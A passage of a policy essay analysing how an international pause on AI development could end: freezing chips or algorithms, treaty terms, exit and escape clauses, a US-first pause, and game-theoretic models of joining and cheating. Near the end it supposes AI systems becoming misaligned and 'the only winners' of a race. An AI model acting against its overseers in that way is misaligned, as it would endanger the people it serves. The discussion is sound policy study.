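Davidson tentatively prefers to freeze the building of chips and data centres first and let algorithms improve slowly. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that developers might have to rely sooner on models whose reasoning people cannot read. But governments could change course later by adding chips, while few would agree to destroy data centres they had already paid for. This is a strong argument for freezing chips first if the halt might collapse. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts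 part of it. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building more data centres is right only if fast scaling has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

### Leicht's argument about a worse restart

Anton Leicht's March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue* opposes a pause because progress would later resume under worse conditions than today's, which Leicht considers surprisingly good. Researchers have needed nearly all the available computing power for each advance, so there is little overhang. Several private companies lead the field, without a monopoly or government control. Democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their voters some influence over the technology.

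A pause would put all of that at risk. If the United States alone stopped, Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move to other countries, where people would have learned to keep AI development out of reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent this, but a single important country that stayed out could attract the whole industry.

Leicht also thinks politicians would probably adopt the wrong kind of pause. The coalition behind a pause includes people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and most of them would be satisfied without a treaty. With an election approaching, politicians would probably pass a domestic moratorium and leave a treaty for later.

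*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the purpose of a pause is to buy time to improve the situation, whereas Leicht treats it like drawing a new hand of cards. It also rejects the claim that present conditions are good, because competition between several companies drives the race and it matters little which country leads if the race ends in extinction. It predicts that the American national security establishment would strongly oppose a pause in one country alone, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one.

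Leicht conceded that the original essay had not properly developed the comparison with drawing a new hand, and argued more specifically that the companies and investors behind today's AI might not survive a pause, but everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. Determined people would look for ways to build it that needed fewer chips and attracted less attention. Governments might also lead the next attempt. Leicht found the prediction about the national security establishment implausibly precise, since officials would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular pause for months or years but unable or unwilling to stop it.

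The revised argument is stronger than the original because it explains how a halt could make the next round of development harder to control. If researchers learned to build dangerous systems with few chips, breakout time would shrink and inspectors would lose their best method of finding violations. Companies that kept earning money from existing systems would have less reason to look for ways around the rules.

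The reply's weakest claim is that the overhang of extra chips hardly matters because removing humans from AI research would speed up progress so much. The AI Futures Project estimates that chips multiply that speed-up, so the two effects make each other worse. The point about buying time is sound, but only if people use the time for alignment research and keep the overhang small.

The two sides also disagree about the bill that prompted the exchange. The moratorium it proposes, sponsored by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI laws. In the discussion after the reply, a participant cites this ban as evidence that a domestic pause can take the rest of the world into account. Leicht had already objected that export controls don't affect the chips other countries own, and that supply chains move over time. If Leicht is right and the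 moratorium lasted several years, the United States would restart with the data centres it had when the moratorium began, while its rivals could have kept building.

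## How uncertainty about the end affects willingness to agree

Before they sign anything, governments and companies will consider the risks that a pause could become permanent or collapse, so doubt about how it would end can prevent it from starting. Dean Ball raised this issue in March 2026 in questions to pause advocates, which Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces. He first asked what metric or objective a pause by the United States and China would have to satisfy, and who would decide whether it had. Finke notes that some people already see the lack of consensus on this point as a barrier to a treaty.

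### A model of the decision to join

Suppose a government values safe AI now at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. It thinks racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 80. A halt that ends as planned is worth 90, because it reduces the danger but delays the benefits. A halt that never ends is worth 30. A halt that collapses is worth 70. This is less than racing from the start, because the overhang makes the new race faster. All these values are illustrative.

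If the halt has probability s of never ending and probability c of collapsing, joining is worth

90(1 − s − c) + 30s + 70c = 90 − 60s − 20c

Joining is therefore better than racing only if 60s + 20c is below 10, where s is the chance that the halt becomes permanent and c is the chance that it collapses. If there is no risk of collapse, the government should refuse once the chance of a permanent halt exceeds about 17%. It can tolerate up to a 50% chance of collapse if there is no risk that the halt becomes permanent. If the chances are 10% for a permanent halt and 20% for collapse, joining and racing are equally good, even though the halt would probably end as planned.

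A government that puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at only 2% values racing at 98 and would not join on any exit terms. Even a halt that removed all danger would gain it just 2 points, so the loss from delay would have to be smaller than 2 points. It would need new evidence about the danger or some unrelated concession. A government that puts the risk at 60% would join even if the halt were more likely than not to be permanent. Exit terms matter most to governments whose estimates fall between these two.

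The model assumes that a government that refuses to join ends up in a race. But such a government might hope that the others will pause while it continues, and a government that has signed might cheat for the same reason.

### Why lasting agreements are harder to negotiate

Many political scientists have argued that countries cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each can punish the other later for cheating now. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts this but shows that the same expectation can also make the first agreement harder to reach.

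In Fearon's model, two governments first bargain over two possible deals, each holding out for the one it prefers. Once one of them gives in, they repeatedly choose whether to keep the deal or cheat. If both care a great deal about the future, the better deal is worth more because it will pay off for longer, and waiting another month for it costs relatively little. Both therefore hold out longer. When they don't settle at once, the average delay is

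d / [r(1 + k₁ + k₂ − d)]

The yearly gains from cooperation add up to 1, and d is the extra share a government gets under its preferred deal. Without an agreement, the governments lose k₁ and k₂ a year, and they discount the future at rate r. In one of Fearon's examples, d is 1, each loss is 5 and r is 10%, which gives an average delay of one year. If r were 5%, the average delay would be two years.

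A halt without an end date would give governments strong reasons to hold out for better terms, because the voting rule, the default and the level of the cap might bind them for decades. Companies would keep racing during the talks, so two extra years of negotiation might delay the treaty until after AI had passed the self-improvement threshold.

Fearon's model also implies that the government with less to lose from failed talks tends to get its way, because it can hold out longer. In talks about AI, that could be the government least worried about catastrophe, so the exit terms might suit that government even if all the others wanted stricter ones.

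If governments expect to be unable to detect cheating, they have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague agreements, or not negotiate. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 fit this prediction, although two governments preparing for a real treaty might start the same way.

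*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested Fearon's theory on a random sample of agreements on many subjects. Those without a fixed term had taken twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This supports the theory, but governments may also choose fixed terms for subjects on which they nearly agree already. The theory is also less clear when governments can propose any compromise instead of choosing between two deals. In some versions that allow this, they settle immediately.

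### Fixed terms and learning

A fixed term limits how long a government can be stuck with a bad bargain. Barbara Koremenos, whose work on notice periods Finke uses, studies this form of insurance in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She argues that states may not commit at all if they expect later events to change what they gain from an agreement.

In an earlier model, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos considers governments that don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits, but learn this from experience and then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more useful a limited term is. It is less useful when noise is high, meaning that outcomes change a lot for reasons other than the agreement.

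Parties to an AI halt would want to know whether the cap hurts American companies more than Chinese ones, and how quickly lagging countries are catching up. A recession or a change in chip export rules could easily hide the answers, so a short first term might end before anyone had learned much. Koremenos's theory is about learning who gains, which is a separate problem from learning whether AI has become safe. A second five-year term would not help show whether AI is safe unless safety research advanced in the meantime.

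Koremenos's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but several countries without nuclear weapons objected. The compromise was a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide on extension. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the conference's outcome as a "package deal", in which permanence came with commitments to stronger reviews and to disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons had used the end of the term to obtain promises, but they gave up the chance to do so again. A country behind in AI could conclude that it should never agree to a permanent cap in exchange for promises.

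*Networked Nonproliferation*, a book about that treaty, cites Koremenos's finding that about half of international security treaties have a limited term, with an average of five years. Finke recommends the same length for an AI treaty. Negotiators would therefore find five years familiar, though the average is no guide to how long alignment research needs.

### Withdrawal and escape clauses

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes withdrawal clauses as insurance policies that encourage more governments to join and to accept deeper commitments. Very strict terms may keep governments from joining, or lead them to violate the treaty when compliance becomes too burdensome.

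Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), the main study of how negotiators write withdrawal clauses, found that 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most clauses required six or twelve months' notice. The study also found that some treaties bar withdrawal for an initial period, which tends to be longer when governments may struggle to keep their promises later. An AI halt would have this problem, since a president who signs it cannot be sure that a successor will believe in it. Drafters could bar withdrawal for the first two or three years, long enough for the halt to show some results, though a government could still leave illegally.

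Governments rarely use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties. This is weak evidence about AI, because few of those treaties required a country to give up anything as valuable as AI progress. Governments can also threaten to leave as leverage. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. A leading AI power could threaten to leave a halt unless the others approved an early restart.

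In the joining model, a clause that lowers the chance of a permanent halt by 10 percentage points is worth having unless it raises the chance of collapse by more than 30 points. But a government that wants the right to leave must usually let everyone else have it too. If each important party has an independent 10% chance of leaving, and any departure ends the halt, the chance of collapse is 19% with two such parties and 41% with five. An easy exit can therefore attract so many signatories that the halt becomes too fragile to be worth joining.

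The possibility that a country will leave may also lead governments to agree to weaker terms. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, this possibility lowers the optimal level of cooperation from the start. Helfer, by contrast, argues that exit rights permit deeper commitments. Both effects are plausible. A right to leave may persuade a hesitant government to accept a strict cap, but partners who expect it to leave may prefer a looser one. A loose cap might be of little use for a halt near the self-improvement threshold.

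An escape clause is milder, because it lets a government suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving the treaty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) show that such clauses can make trade agreements both easier to sign and longer lasting, provided that using them carries a suitable penalty. If the penalty is too light, governments suspend their obligations constantly, and if it is too heavy, they abandon the agreement when political pressure at home becomes intense. Rosendorff and Milner present this partly as an answer to Fearon, since governments have less reason to fight over the original terms if they can get occasional relief from them.

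Practice has not matched the theory very well. According to Helfer, members of the main post-war trade agreement used its emergency clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The compensation and retaliation meant to discourage its use almost disappeared. Governments increasingly had to prove that particular circumstances justified an exception, and other governments could challenge the claim before a tribunal.

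A similar clause for AI might let a government exceed the compute cap for one training run, perhaps to defend its networks against a wave of cyberattacks, if it proved the need and admitted inspectors. But a model trained above the cap would remain useful after the emergency, and its developers would remember how they built it, whereas an emergency tariff has little lasting effect once a government removes it. The government would have to delete the model or share it with the other parties, and neither would fully undo the gain. Escape clauses seem better suited to reversible measures, such as temporarily running more copies of an existing model.

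### What each party wants from the ending

The leading country has the most to lose from a pause that lets others catch up. The United States is about seven months ahead of China by Finke's estimate, and a cap would let Chinese developers reach the same level while American ones waited. The leader will therefore tend to want a short pause, a quick exit and a restart that preserves its lead. Finke adds that if the leader cared most about reducing risk, a larger lead would allow a more accurate exit rule, though the rule would be somewhat harder to verify and set a somewhat worse precedent. A country that could be overtaken within months is less able to wait for good evidence.

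A country that is behind risks being kept there by the halt. Existing systems stay in use, so the leader would keep gaining money and military advantages from its better models. If the leader could also veto the restart, it could keep its lead for as long as it liked. The follower would want a cap high enough to let it catch up, equal voting rights, and a term that expires. These demands conflict with the leader's, except that both might prefer a fixed term to an indefinite halt.

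*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses how countries use exit terms as concessions to win over a rising state. For example, the United States could offer China an early review of the cap instead of chips or technology. The United States would give up little at first, but China might have much more bargaining power by the time of the review.

Companies fear that investors will leave and that their data centres will lose value before a restart. Suppose investors discount future profits at 10% a year and each annual review has a probability q of ending the halt. A dollar of profit earned at the restart is worth q/(q + 0.1) dollars today, which is 67 cents if q is 20% but only 17 cents if q is 2%. If the halt were certain to last five years, the average wait when q is 20%, the dollar would be worth 62 cents. On this calculation, investors should worry less about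 not knowing the date than about a low chance of a restart at each review. A date would still help companies arrange loans and keep staff.

Some companies also believe that their lead makes the world safer. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works better when the responsible company is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that thinks this way has a sincere safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to resist a halt that would erase its lead.

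Safety advocates mostly fear an early restart. Compared with governments, they may also see a permanent halt as a smaller loss and a collapse as a greater one. Suppose an advocate values a permanent halt at 75 and a collapse at 50, and otherwise agrees with the government in the model. The table compares two exit rules with opposite defaults.

| Exit rule | Chance of never ending | Chance of collapse | Value to the government | Value to the advocate |
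|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues until lifted | 20% | 10% | 76 | 83 |
| Lapses unless renewed | 2% | 35% | 82 | 76 |

Both sides value racing at 80, so each would accept the rule that the other rejects. Better verification could help, because it would lower the chance that the pause collapses under either rule without raising the chance that it becomes permanent.

Advocates who insist on the safest rule may also get no halt at all. If strict terms would improve on racing by 8 points but have a 20% chance of winning enough signatures, their expected gain is 1.6 points. Looser terms that would improve on racing by 4 points and have a 60% chance would have an expected gain of 2.4 points. Reassurance about how the pause will end can also make agreement more likely. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and presented safety as the way to enjoy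 the growth that AI could bring.

### Pausing before China agrees

On December 1, 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a pause that would begin without waiting for a treaty. According to Lifland, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Either Plan A or the MIRI draft could serve as the basis. American development would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. It would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

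Under this plan, the initial American pause could end solely because of what China did, even if AI were as dangerous as before. A joint slowdown, however, would last until researchers knew with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely.

For the leading country, that makes the initial pause easier to accept, because there is almost no chance of getting stuck in a permanent halt while a rival advances. The plan also gives China a reason to negotiate, since refusing would bring American competition back. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has argued that key groups may not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority or at least a possibility. A pause that costs American companies money would signal this much more strongly than another statement.

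However, China might do best by prolonging the talks. It could keep developing AI while the United States paused, and would close the current gap in about seven months. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years. By Fearon's reasoning, delay hurts the pausing country more, so it is more likely to give in. Westover's point that Chinese progress depends partly on American advances suggests that China would catch up more slowly, but the United States could not count on that.

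The signal is also ambiguous. A Chinese official might ask why Americans who believe that further development could kill everyone would resume it because of a rival. Restarting could still be the better choice if, for example, a slow American restart carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and leaving development to China carried a 40% risk. But this assumes China would be the more reckless developer, which its government is unlikely to accept. The official might conclude instead that the Americans care more about winning than about safety.

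Someone in Washington would also have to judge whether China was "determined to race", and companies that wanted to restart would have a strong reason to exaggerate China's progress. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers.

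The United States could reduce these problems by setting a short term for its pause in advance, perhaps three months, and extending it only if China took steps that outsiders could check, such as declaring its large data centres. China would then gain less from stalling, and the United States could decide whether to extend the pause based on China's actions instead of guesses about its intentions. Restarting would not show that AI was safe, so the slower pace and safety requirements that followed would still be very important.

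Amodei's November essay rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe it couldn't be built safely. In the joining model, the last two reasons correspond to large losses from delay and a fairly low risk from continuing. The first is an objection to a unilateral pause, and mostly no longer applies if China verifiably pauses too.

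He made that distinction himself a week later. On December 6 he wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low", but added "we should try". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Anthropic said something close to this in June, and Fudan University in Shanghai also read that statement as a conditional proposal that would need both countries.

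Amodei and the AI Futures Project now agree that a verified joint pause is worth seeking. They disagree about whether the United States should stop first, and the answer depends heavily on how much time safety requires. If a modest slowdown is enough, the United States can use its existing lead to slow down without China's consent. If safety takes many years, as Lifland believes, no American lead is long enough, and an early pause might be worthwhile even if it only slightly improved the odds of a treaty. Neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project has published an estimate of how much a unilateral pause would change those odds.

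### The argument that no pause can work

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational government would keep to a pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Ordinary agreements survive because the parties expect to meet again and would lose the benefits of future cooperation by cheating. The essay argues that AI is different because the first country to pass some level of capability could win permanently, and nobody could punish it afterwards. It also argues that governments could not verify compliance, since forbidden research might look like safety work until it crossed that level.

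The essay then applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a government got and what it could have got by choosing differently. A government that pauses while a rival secretly wins would regret it enormously. One that cheats and gets caught would suffer only sanctions or a limited attack. The essay concludes that a government should cheat, and that more uncertainty about a rival's intentions strengthens the case for cheating.

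In repeated-game theory, cooperation does not require any chance that the game will go on forever, contrary to the essay's claim. An arrangement with a 10% chance of ending each year will eventually end, but players can still benefit from cooperating because it will probably last another year. The essay accepts that the theory can handle endings imposed from outside, and objects that here a player ends the game by winning. That objection is stronger, but a cheat still needs time to reach the winning level, so others can punish it if they can detect and stop the project first.

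A more serious problem with the minimax argument, as a commenter on the essay points out, is that AI systems could be the only winners. In the table below, a government gets 100 if it races and its AI is safe, 0 if it races and its AI is misaligned, 90 if a pause holds, and 10 if a rival cheats and overtakes it with safe AI.

| Situation | Value of racing | Value of pausing | Regret from racing | Regret from pausing |
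|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses, early AI would be safe | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Rival pauses, early AI would be misaligned | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Rival cheats, early AI would be safe | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rival cheats, early AI would be misaligned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst regret is 90 for either choice, so the rule no longer favours racing. Its result would also be the same whether the chance of a rival cheating was 1% or 99%, because the rule ignores probabilities.

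The essay's author replied that the danger of misalignment leaves the verification problem unchanged, because nobody could tell whether a rival was using its computing power for alignment research or to cheat. The commenter had suggested preventing anyone from building very advanced chip factories or giant data centres, which inspectors could check more easily than software. The author agreed that this proposal was stronger, but noted that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, which better algorithms might reach with fewer chips. The author also worried that the governments most likely to cheat would be the most reckless ones. These are good reasons to expect a pause to be fragile, but they fall well short of showing that it is impossible.

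The same commenter raised a problem that applies even to a successful halt. While AI is very dangerous, a government has little reason to cheat, because it would probably destroy itself too. As researchers make AI safer, cheating becomes more tempting. With the values used earlier, cheating is worth 50 when the risk of catastrophe is 50%, compared with 90 for a halt that ends as planned. Once research has cut the risk to 5%, cheating is worth 95, and a government might prefer it to waiting several more years for approval.

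The temptation to restart early would be smaller if the agreed restart were only weeks away. The dangerous period is therefore the time between governments privately concluding that AI is safe enough and the official judge agreeing. A slow or unpredictable approval process would lengthen that period and could cause the pause to collapse just as the research was succeeding.
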